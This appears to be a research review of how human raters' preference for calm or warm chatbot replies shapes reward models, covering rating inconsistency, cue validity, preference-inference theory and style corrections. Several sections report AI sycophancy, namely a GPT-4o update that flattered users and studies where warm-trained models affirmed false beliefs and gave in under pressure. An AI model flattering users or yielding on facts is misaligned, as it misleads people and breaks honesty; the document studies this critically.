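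## Considered preference or quick heuristic

A rater who picks the calmer of two texts may simply like calm writing (taste), may take calmness as a sign of something else, usually accuracy (a cue), or may be swayed by calmness in a way they would disown if they learned of it (bias). The recorded vote looks the same in every case, but taste is a reason for a developer to make a chatbot calmer, reliance on a cue is a reason to make it more accurate, and bias is a reason to discount the vote.

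A considered preference is stable, and the person would still endorse it after learning relevant information and reflecting. A preference based on taste can qualify. A heuristic is a quick rule for judging a text by an easily seen feature instead of the quality at issue. A rater who relies on calmness as a cue is using a heuristic, though it may be a sensible one.

### Choosing again after a fact-check

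Imagine that 100 raters compare two answers to a man whose boiler has lost pressure. Both tell him to open the filling valve until the gauge reads 1.5 bar. One is calm, and the other adds "Ugh, how annoying!!" and "You've got this!" Sixty raters choose the calm answer. A heating engineer then confirms that the two answers are equally accurate and complete, and the raters choose again.

| Why raters chose the calm answer | Their second choice | Their view of whether calmness should count |
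|---|---|---|
| Taste | Still the calm answer | Yes, because they prefer reading it |
| Cue | Either answer, depending on what else they like | No longer, because they now know both are accurate |
| Bias | Often still the calm answer, perhaps with a new explanation | No |

The engineer's report removes the reason for relying on a cue, but raters would make much the same second choice whether they were guided by taste or bias. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask raters whether they want calmness to count, and some will give whichever answer sounds more respectable. The researcher would learn more by showing raters how often they had chosen calm text across many pairs and letting them decide whether to correct their votes for that tendency.

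If the calm answer's share fell from 60% to 53%, the report would seem to have removed seven points of its advantage. But people change their answers for no clear reason, so a control group would need to choose twice without any report. Raters might also take "equally accurate" as a hint that they should have no preference, which would make the cue seem more important than it is.

The confidence heuristic behaves at least partly like a cue, since listeners stopped favouring a confident witness once they learned the witness had made a mistake. Experiments on emotional tone have held the facts constant, but a rater who isn't told this can still think the calm version is more accurate.

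### Why the ratings might be shallow

The argument that choices of calmer text are shallow has these premises:

1. Raters respond to surface features, such as calm wording.
2. These features are poor guides to the quality of a text.
3. Raters would revise their choices if they knew this and thought it over.

If all of these hold, the votes don't reflect the raters' considered preferences, and a model trained on the votes learns something the raters would reject.

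The argument depends mostly on the claim about revision. Someone who likes calm prose for its own sake needn't care whether calmness predicts accuracy. Finding that calmness is a poor guide to accuracy undermines a preference for it only if the rater was using it as one. Responding to tone isn't a mistake in itself, because tone is part of what people want from a reply, especially one about a bereavement.

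### One rater, one reply, several scores

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded judgements don't reflect a genuine preference. They cite decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. To look for this in feedback data, they searched PRISM for participants who had scored the same exchange more than once.

One participant greeted a chatbot with "Hello" and received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant gave this exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100 on a scale up to 100. In another exchange, about whether Kanye West is a good role model, the chatbot replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character means looking carefully at their statements and actions. One participant scored that reply both 87 and 54.

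Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 such cases into four classes.

| Class | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | 36.5 | The greeting |
| Constructed preference: a judgement assembled on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | The reply about Kanye West |
| Measurement artifact: a misread or misunderstood task | 4 | 31.0 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
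| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

The reply about Kanye West is the most relevant to muted language. A reader can reasonably see a neutral answer as balanced or as evasive. If the same person could take either view on different occasions, a single score for neutrality partly reflects which view came to mind.

These cases can't show how common such instability is, because Ghafouri and colleagues kept only pairs of scores at least 15 points apart and don't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores. They do report that 136 of 683 pairs of similar exchanges (20%) had a gap that large. But in 70 of those 136 pairs, the prompt was the same and the chatbot's reply was different, which is a good reason to give a different score.

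The researchers also did the classification themselves, judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange, and they report no check on whether independent coders would agree. They find some reassurance in the result that all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, while none of the 18 subjective, value-laden or task-based ones were. But that result partly follows from their method, because they considered the type of content, among other things, when classifying each exchange.

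Context may also explain some of the swings in scores. PRISM participants scored up to four replies side by side, and the matching didn't require the other replies to be the same. "Hi there!" might deserve a high score next to three refusals and a low one next to three friendlier greetings. Some exchanges also came in the middle of longer conversations, where earlier messages could have affected the score.

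A second dataset, PluriHarms, provides a more direct test of sensitivity to wording. Its 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent in meaning. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. These gaps support the premise that raters respond to surface features, although the wordings differed in technical detail, not calmness.

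Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency can bias results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale could explain part of this, because an annotator who scores almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. High scores and consistency would then go together even if consistent annotators were no more thoughtful.

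Random answers favour neither side, so they dilute whatever preference exists and can't by themselves produce a preference for calm text. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone won about 54.5% of the time. If 40% of those votes were random, the remaining votes would have favoured that tone 57.5% of the time, since 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 57.5% = 54.5%. Instability is therefore a reason to distrust individual votes and small samples, but it doesn't explain a recurring advantage for one tone.

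### How well calm wording predicts accuracy

Cue validity is how well a visible feature, such as calm wording, predicts a hidden quality, such as accuracy. Forecasting is a good place to measure it, because people explain their predictions in writing and events later show who was right.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 2,284 people who had explained their forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public prediction site. They ranked these people by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04. The ranking also accounted for each question's difficulty.

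The 500 best forecasters used less emotional language than the 500 worst and expressed more uncertainty, so calm wording and hedging were both valid cues to skill among these forecasters. The best forecasters used fewer pronouns overall but slightly more first-person ones such as "I", so this result doesn't support treating an impersonal tone as a sign of skill.

These cues may not help a reader much. A program that used single words and word pairs could distinguish the top 500 from the bottom 500 about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used only emotion, readability and parts of speech was right 59% of the time. Emotional tone alone would probably be less accurate, and these figures exclude everyone in the middle of the ranking, who would be harder to tell apart.

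Zong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their second dataset, about 16,000 notes by 19 financial analysts predicting company earnings. This time they compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones, and the more accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements. They suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, while each person hedges most when least likely to be right. Analysts who hedged more did tend to make smaller errors, but 19 people are far too few to settle whether skilled people hedge more.

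If they are right, a rater should read a hedge differently depending on who wrote the two replies. Take an invented pair of forecasters:

| | Share of answers hedged | Hedged answers correct | Plain answers correct | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 50% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Careless forecaster | 10% | 40% | 60% | 58% |

For either forecaster, a plain answer is 20 percentage points more likely to be correct than a hedged one. But when the two forecasters' answers are compared and only one is hedged, the hedged answer is correct 67% of the time and the plain one 63%, because the hedge usually comes from the careful forecaster. A rater who avoids hedged answers would therefore choose well between two replies from the same chatbot, but badly between replies from two different chatbots.

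Later work found a weaker link between hedging and skill. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) analysed tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Its first study covered 485 paid online workers, and its second covered four years of the Good Judgment Project, including the "superforecasters" whom the organisers had selected for their past accuracy. The table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two forecasters chosen at random, the one whose writing shows more of the feature is also the more accurate, assuming that both the feature and accuracy follow bell curves.

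| Feature of the written explanation | First study: correlation | Chance | Second study: correlation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.17 | 55% | 0.03 | 51% |
| Comparison with similar past events | 0.18 | 56% | 0.32 | 60% |
| Weighing of conflicting considerations | 0.20 | 56% | 0.28 | 59% |

In the larger second study, forecasters' use of tentative words did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. Training in probability made forecasters more accurate but slightly reduced their use of such words. A rater would do better to check whether the writer had looked up how often similar things happen, which takes more effort than noticing a "perhaps" but far less than checking the forecast itself.

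In explanations of the same length, superforecasters and people working in teams used more informal words and more first-person pronouns than other forecasters did. This probably reflects the friendly way teammates write to one another, but a rater who marked these explanations down for chattiness would often have penalised the better forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues didn't measure emotional intensity, so the evidence that calm forecasters are better comes from Zong and colleagues.

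Research on misinformation also tests whether emotional wording is a warning sign. *The fingerprints of misinformation* (Carrasco-Farré, 2022) used software to score 92,112 online articles for positive and negative words. According to its headline result, misinformation relied on negative sentiment ten times as much as factual news did. It also appealed to morality 37% more.

The "ten times" figure is less useful than it sounds. Factual articles had an average sentiment score of −0.19, which is so close to zero that almost any other average would be many times larger. Fake news averaged −3.51, but single articles ranged from about −32 to 28, which means many fake and factual articles must have had similar scores. Junk science, which includes dubious health claims, averaged 2.52, more positive than factual news, so a reader who distrusted only angry articles would miss it.

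The labels also apply to whole websites. All the factual articles came from *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Guardian*, so the comparison may partly measure the house style of three newspapers. Restraint can still help a reader guess what kind of publisher an article comes from, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a particular claim is true, and anyone who wants to spread a falsehood can write it calmly.

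That last problem is more serious for chatbots. A forecaster's calm or tentative wording may reflect how that person thinks, but a developer can change a chatbot's tone with one instruction without changing its knowledge. If raters reward calmness because it used to accompany accuracy, training will make chatbots sound calmer whether or not they become more accurate.

### Whether raters would revise their choices

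The scores in PRISM changed even though nobody had given the participants new information or asked them to reconsider. A person who moves from 87 to 54 hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake and might return to 87 the next week. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore provide evidence that some judgements are unstable, which counts against calling them considered, but they don't show which judgement the participants would settle on after reflection. Someone who reflected on the neutral reply about Kanye West might well decide that it deserved the higher score.

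Stable choices don't prove reflection either. A rater could choose the calm text every time out of habit, and so pass any test based on repeated items, yet be embarrassed to learn of the habit. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Repetition can't reveal that people interpret a word like "helpful" differently if each person sticks to one interpretation.

People may also endorse a shortcut they know is imperfect. Suppose checking two answers properly takes ten minutes, and choosing the calmer one gives a 55% chance of picking the more accurate. A worker paid a few cents per comparison could defend choosing the calmer answer after any amount of reflection. The company training a model on those comparisons has a much stronger reason to object, since the model will repeat the error in millions of conversations. Whether raters would revise their choices therefore depends on what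 they think the choices are for, and a researcher who asks them to reconsider should first tell them how a developer will use their votes.

The evidence that raters' preference for muted language is a quick heuristic is therefore mixed. Raters clearly respond to the surface of a text, and calm wording is at best a weak guide to accuracy. But researchers have largely not tested whether raters would change their minds about tone on reflection. Some raters who preferred impersonal replies gave reasons they would probably stand by, such as getting more information in fewer words.

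### Is calm a fair standard?

Even a considered preference for calm could be a bad standard for judging what people write. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young raised this objection against theories of democracy centred on reasoned argument. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), she argues that these theories tend to equate objectivity with a lack of emotion, so listeners discount a claim when the speaker sounds angry or hurt. Controlled, general speech comes more easily to people whose education and social position have prepared them for it. Others may get a turn to speak without being taken seriously. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young calls this "internal exclusion" and proposes giving greetings, rhetoric and storytelling a recognised place beside argument.

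Amia Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) defends both anger and the right to show it. Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt, meaning that it responds in proportion to a real wrong, even when it is counterproductive. This is her reply to critics of political anger, who often point out that it backfires. Victims of injustice may then have to choose between feeling what their situation merits and doing what would improve it. Srinivasan considers having to make this choice an injustice in its own right, which she calls "affective injustice".

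This distinction makes the usual question put to raters ambiguous. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot to improve a letter to a landlord who has ignored the mould in her son's bedroom for a year. Raters may prefer a version without her anger because it seems more likely to get the mould removed. They are then judging tactics, but their answer to "which letter is better?" counts as a judgement about the letter. A model trained on such votes could routinely remove anger that the writer had good reason to express and wanted to keep.

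The case for calm language starts with the reader, who can find it harder to question an angry text because doubting the claim feels like siding with the wrongdoer. Seneca recommended delay as the best remedy for anger because it allows time for judgement. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger normally includes a wish for payback, which does nothing to repair the harm. Carrasco-Farré cites experiments in which people who were thinking analytically were less inclined to share fake news. But those experiments concern the reader's state of mind, and a moving text doesn't always stop its reader from thinking.

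Calm can also protect people with little power, because the powerful get angry too and usually have less to lose by it. A demand for emotion can exclude people just as a demand for calm can, as when listeners disbelieve a rape complainant because she is composed. Young still kept a norm of reasonableness, which requires people to be willing to listen and change their minds.

The two sides are partly talking about different texts. Young and Srinivasan have the stronger case when people describe wrongs done to them, because anger is part of what these people are reporting and a listener who insists on calm is asking them to leave part of it out. The argument for calm is stronger when a reader needs to judge a factual claim that is hard to check. Most chatbot answers make such claims, and the chatbot is not describing a wrong done to it. Reddit comments, personal testimony and letters that a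 chatbot edits for its users are different, but a general preference for calm would treat them the same way as chatbot answers.

### Quick approval of warm replies

Raters can reward warmth as thoughtlessly as they reward calm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and support their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and that this probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

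Before the release, small user trials suggested that people liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A person who enjoys a flattering reply may later realise that they would have been praised whatever they had written.

The public record doesn't show that the people who complained about flattering replies had earlier given them a thumbs-up, so this may not be a case of raters disowning their earlier choices, although it looks like one. Flattery is also different from warmth, since a kind reply can tell someone that a plan is foolish.

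In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth and agreement can be separated so easily in practice. They took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to preserve the content, and trained five models to imitate the warmer replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

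| Question as the user put it | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief ("I think the answer is London") | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points. These must describe particular models or conditions, because the averages for the four sets of questions range from 4.9 to 8.6. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the study, also reports that instructing two models to be warm, rather than training them, had a similar but smaller and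 less consistent effect.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations, including a version that kept the chatbots' original replies, without added warmth. Models trained on that version often got worse too. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, a small Llama model fell from 74% correct to 65% whether or not the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

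That doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models held up so well after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. The two studies used different models, and small models like those in the later study may lose more from any extra training. The original replies and the cold rewrites may also have differed in more than tone.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment is more helpful because its training examples resembled the tests. They compared replies that were warm on every subject with replies whose tone suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Uniform warmth now did little or no harm on general knowledge and common misconceptions, but it lowered scores on a test of whether models contradict their stated beliefs under pressure.

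| Model | Honesty score before training | After uniformly warm training | After training with tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The test has only 125 questions, so each score could be off by eight or nine points, but the uniformly warm version scored lowest for all three models. Some of the difference may arise because the other version included firm replies to mistaken users. The two studies suggest that a warm chatbot can be accurate about facts, but that uniform warmth makes a model more likely to give in when honesty requires contradicting someone.

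Raters did not choose between the versions in either study. The results are more worrying because a sad user may well approve of a reply that confirms a false belief, and people already accept wrong answers more readily from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one. In that situation a cooler tone would be a valid cue to accuracy, and raters who relied on it would be rewarding accurate replies.

Quick reactions on social media favour a different kind of emotion. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm selected for users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured posts likely to attract engagement, such as likes and replies. It showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents, but when asked, users did not prefer the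 political posts it had selected.

People therefore clicked on and replied to intense posts that they didn't endorse when asked. A reader who wants calmer political posts may still stop to answer an infuriating one. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by users' stated preferences, which reduced the anger but may have strengthened echo chambers, partly because people gave low ratings to posts from the other side.

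## What comparisons can teach about values

A developer who wants to know whether raters value calm has to work backwards from their choices. The simplest way is to treat a reply's score in the Bradley-Terry formula as the sum of two parts:

score = value of the content + w × m

Here m is 1 for a calm reply and 0 for an excited one, and w is the weight raters give to calmness in their choices. If a calm reply and an excited one have the same content, their scores differ by w. When w is 0.4, raters choose the calm reply about 60% of the time.

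The weight can itself have three sources:

w = taste + (value of accuracy × expected gain in accuracy) + bias

Suppose three raters each consider a correct reply worth 4 points more than a wrong one.

| Rater | Taste | Value of accuracy × expected gain | Bias | w | Chooses the calm reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values calm | 0.4 | 4 × 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Uses calm as evidence | 0 | 4 × 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
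| Is biased by calm | 0 | 4 × 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |

The second rater expects calm replies to be correct 10 percentage points more often. With a million more votes of the same kind, we could measure w very precisely but still not tell which rater cast them. Yet if a chatbot became calmer without becoming more accurate, only the first rater would be better off, even though a reward model would record a gain of 0.4 for all three.

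Even w is hard to measure when content and tone are correlated. If the calm replies in a dataset also have better content, worth 0.3 points on average, they will win about 67% of the time, and a developer who ignores the content will estimate w at 0.7.

### Why more behaviour doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching the raters in many more situations isn't enough to separate their values from their mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores everything that could happen, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

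Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, meaning a process that turns a reward function into behaviour. The crudest planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Raters who vote for calm replies may therefore want calm, want excitement but reliably pick the wrong reply, or have no preference. Without further assumptions, a developer who acts on one of these explanations can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

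Scientists usually dismiss odd explanations by preferring simpler ones, but here that doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A planner that just repeats the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero, takes little more code than the behaviour itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and always pursues what they want least, adds only a little code to the original explanation. A realistic account needs far more detail. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. (That realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports with arguments and doesn't prove.)

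To infer values from comparisons, a researcher needs a "normative assumption", meaning an assumption about what people value or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation. One example is that choices made with accurate information count for more than choices made without it. If raters stop preferring calm language after a fact-check, a researcher who makes this assumption can conclude that calm was only a cue for accuracy. The assumption is reasonable, but no experiment on raters could establish it.

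Asking raters what they value doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. The answers can also depend on what people have just heard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after the experimenters argued for one solution.

The theorem is less damaging to research on tone than it sounds, because everyday assumptions about people rule out absurd explanations, such as raters hating calm text and choosing it by mistake every time. But those assumptions don't show whether raters choose calm text because of taste, reliance on a cue or bias, since all three are ordinary explanations.

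### What the reward model can't see

Pooling votes from many people adds another difficulty. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater was, what they took "better" to mean and how they felt that day.

They prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks replies by the Borda count, the voting rule mentioned earlier. That ranking depends much more on how many people prefer a reply than on how strongly they prefer it. Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants makes a reply 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points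 better for the other 20%. The average user gains 3.2 points, but 80% of votes go to the reply that leaves the grants out. If people choose more consistently when they care more, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the reply that mentions the grants still gets only about 42% of the votes.

The same could happen with tone. Most people who ask about redundancy pay may slightly prefer a brisk answer, while the few who lost their job that morning would benefit a lot from some acknowledgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from such choices, even with unlimited data, so comparisons can't reliably reveal this difference.

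One way to detect whether comparisons mix different standards is to train a reward model to give each reply a range of scores, then calculate how much of the total variation comes from differences between replies. Researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the researchers combined them. The drop shows that the combined labels mix different standards, though a researcher still has to find out what those standards are.

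A developer can also use the range cautiously, by ranking each reply on the low end of its scores. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, one version of this method cut the share of cases in which the reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one from 32.1% to 13.4%. The same caution could have an unwelcome effect on tone, because a warm reply that some people love and others dislike has a wide range, which would lead the developer to favour a bland one.

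### Mistaking a cue or a local taste for a general value

If a developer treats a cue to accuracy as something raters value for its own sake, the cue stops working. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are calm and 70% of those are correct, while the other half are excited and 60% of those are correct. Training then makes every answer calm but leaves overall accuracy at 65%. Calm wording no longer helps readers find the better answers, and readers who still expect 70% of calm answers to be correct will trust the chatbot too much.

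A real preference can also cause problems if raters hold it in only one setting and the model applies it everywhere. Suppose 95% of comparisons concern everyday questions, for which w is 0.4, and 5% concern a death in the family, for which w is −2. Raters choose the calm reply 60% of the time for everyday questions and 12% of the time for bereavement. A reward model with a single weight would fit the pooled figure of about 57%, so it would favour calm replies to mourners too.

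Whether muted language suits an emergency depends on whether it is unemotional or hedged. A person whose father has collapsed probably doesn't want exclamation marks and emojis. But "it may be advisable to consider contacting emergency services" is hedged, impersonal, and slower to read than "Call an ambulance now." A general preference for "muted" text would not distinguish low emotion from hedging.

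Reward models can do better than a single weight on tone because they take the prompt as input, so they can learn that tone matters differently after a death. For that, they need enough examples, and the user has to mention the death. Someone who asks only what a funeral costs may be grieving or writing a school essay, so the relevant context is again hidden from the model.

### Pairs that differ only in tone

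Matched pairs are the most direct way to keep differences in content from being mistaken for an effect of tone, but they are harder to make than they seem. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews to begin with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, a change that a reward model ought to ignore. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which in one example raised the review's score from −7.6 to −5.6.

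Rewriting a reply to change one trait can also change others, for example by removing typos, so some researchers rewrite twice. To test calmness, they would have a model turn an excited reply into a calm one, then turn the calm version back into an excited one, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Typos don't affect this comparison because both rewrites have lost them. When the researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, simpler comparisons wrongly showed that starting with a vowel lowered the score, while double rewriting put the effect near zero. On real reward models, comparing replies without rewriting them overstated the effect of length and understated the effect of positive sentiment.

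Double rewriting removes side effects only if they are the same in both directions. Changes in tone may well not meet this condition, because a model is likely to add words when it makes a reply warmer and remove them when it makes one calmer. Rewriting can also change what a text claims. To make one of the film reviews more positive, GPT-4o changed "the worst movie" to "the best movie", which reversed the writer's opinion as well as the feeling. Anyone using the method to study tone should check that the two versions have similar lengths and make the same claims.

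In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They exaggerated one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and collected three people's choices on each of 100 pairs per feature. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was 0.36 for one strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

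The result for vagueness is relevant to hedging because a text can be vague without hedging. "Exercise helps with weight, supports health, and enhances well-being" sounds confident but gives very little information. Reward models that penalise "probably" may therefore still reward a reply that makes no specific claims.

However, three raters per pair is a weak standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) estimates a reliability of 0.24 for one person's rating of a written reply and 0.74 for the average of about nine people's ratings. The usual formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.49 for three people. Some of the disagreement between reward models and people must therefore be noise in the human votes.

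When researchers can't rewrite the replies, they can use a regression to adjust for style. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), this shows what people would prefer if every reply had the same style. *VisionArena* (2024), which collects votes on answers about images, found that the adjustment had a large effect on rankings for image captions. It suggests that users may choose by style when both descriptions are reasonable. If tone also works as a tie-breaker, a high win rate for calm replies wouldn't mean that people would give up any accuracy to get one.

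Who does the rating also matters. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that adjusting for style substantially changed how well the models predicted crowd votes but hardly changed how well they predicted expert ratings. The experts may have cared less about style, or strict quality control may have made their ratings more consistent. Either way, better rating conditions might achieve some of what developers now attempt with statistical adjustments for style.

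Neither method splits w into its parts, because raters can still take calmness as evidence of accuracy.

### Asking raters for more than a choice

Repeating items adds little to the cost of a preference dataset. A developer can show raters some pairs twice to learn how much of the disagreement comes from raters contradicting themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar exchanges they had rated. That is hard to reconcile with their overall figure of 20%, unless many participants had only a few such exchanges or the median excludes participants who were consistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in their other dataset, PluriHarms, so a company couldn't use those traits to screen for it when hiring. It is still unknown whether removing inconsistent raters makes a better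 reward model. Repeating items also can't reveal a bias that raters apply consistently.

Separate ratings for accuracy and tone address the problem more directly. If one rater judges "better" by correctness and another by kindness, a single question mixes their standards, as it did in the combined HH-RLHF data. But asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers specifically about factual errors, and they still missed most of the errors in assertive replies. It would be better for experts to check the facts and for ordinary users to say which tone they like. This costs more, but each group can answer the question it is given.

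Raters' written reasons help explain their votes. For instance, some raters who chose less human-like replies wanted fewer words, while others objected to a machine saying it was sorry. Written reasons are least useful for detecting bias, because people tend not to notice their own biases. A rater swayed by calm wording may sincerely write that the calm reply was "more accurate".

Informed re-rating, in which raters choose again after learning which reply is accurate, is the only one of these methods aimed directly at separating a cue from a taste. An experiment on a simple computer game suggests that it needs careful controls. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare two short routes of a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.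 People could sensibly judge a route by the points earned so far or by how far the driving fell short of the best possible play, which the researchers call regret.

In an experiment with 124 people, researchers showed one group each route's points and another group its regret, without telling either group to use the number. A third group saw neither. Each number moved people's choices towards the standard it measured. Everyone had already learned how the game scored points, so the effect didn't come simply from learning the rules.

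If raters respond to chatbot replies in the same way, showing them an accuracy score will lead them to give accuracy more weight, partly just because the score is visible. A warmth score might do the same for warmth. If raters' preference for calm replies dropped after they saw a fact-check, the drop would then overstate how much they had used calm as evidence of accuracy. To control for this, researchers could show another group of raters equally prominent but irrelevant information, such as which reply the chatbot wrote first. No study has yet tested tone this way.

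Personalisation is the right remedy when people have different tastes. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of how well reward models adapt to a particular user, treats confidence and warmth as separate style preferences. That is sensible, since someone may want a doctor's chatbot to be both frank about its doubts and kind. But a personalised model would give each biased rater more of whatever biases them. Ghafouri and colleagues add that there is nothing to personalise when a rater has no stable preference, and that the developer should clarify the question when raters disagree about what "helpful" means. Letting users choose a tone in the settings avoids some of the guesswork about what they prefer, though they can still choose badly.

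All of this makes each comparison more expensive. Broukhim and colleagues suggest saving money by having an AI model rate both replies first, because people tend to agree more when the AI's ratings are far apart. In their data, one person's rating matched the whole panel's choice 76 to 78% of the time for pairs with the largest gaps between AI ratings, and about half the time for pairs with the smallest. Using two raters for pairs with large gaps and three for the rest would cut the cost of the large-gap pairs by about a third.

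### Does removing the effect of tone discard something people value?

Critics of these corrections can fairly object that tone is part of a good reply. If raters like calm prose for its own sake, subtracting w from every score removes a real benefit along with any bias. The loss would be worst where tone matters most, as in a reply to a bereaved person. A reply with all the right information in the wrong tone would be a bad one, but after the adjustment it would score as highly as a kind one.

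Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a reward model should favour a feature about as often as people do when everything else is equal. A correction therefore doesn't have to eliminate the model's preference for that feature. If people choose the calm version of the same reply 55% of the time and the reward model chooses it 90% of the time, the developer should bring the model down to 55%.

Their correction shows what can go wrong otherwise. They trained reward models on extra pairs in which the reply with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the models favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery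 less often, so the extra training pushed them below the human rate for lists and further below it for flattery.

Matching the human rate is only a partial answer, because that rate includes people's biases and their reliance on cues. Developers could improve the target by having raters compare the replies again with more information. Suppose w is 0.4 at first and 0.15 once raters know that both replies are equally accurate. A developer could then keep the 0.15, which corresponds to choosing the calm reply about 54% of the time, and treat the other 0.25 as a demand for accuracy. Some of the 0.15 might still be bias, and to remove it the developer would have to ask raters whether they want calmness to count.

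Leaderboards can publish rankings both with and without an adjustment for style, so there is less need to choose between them. The unadjusted ranking shows which chatbot people prefer as it is, and the adjusted one estimates which they would prefer if style were equal. Readers can use whichever fits their purpose.

### Text, speech and the wording of the question

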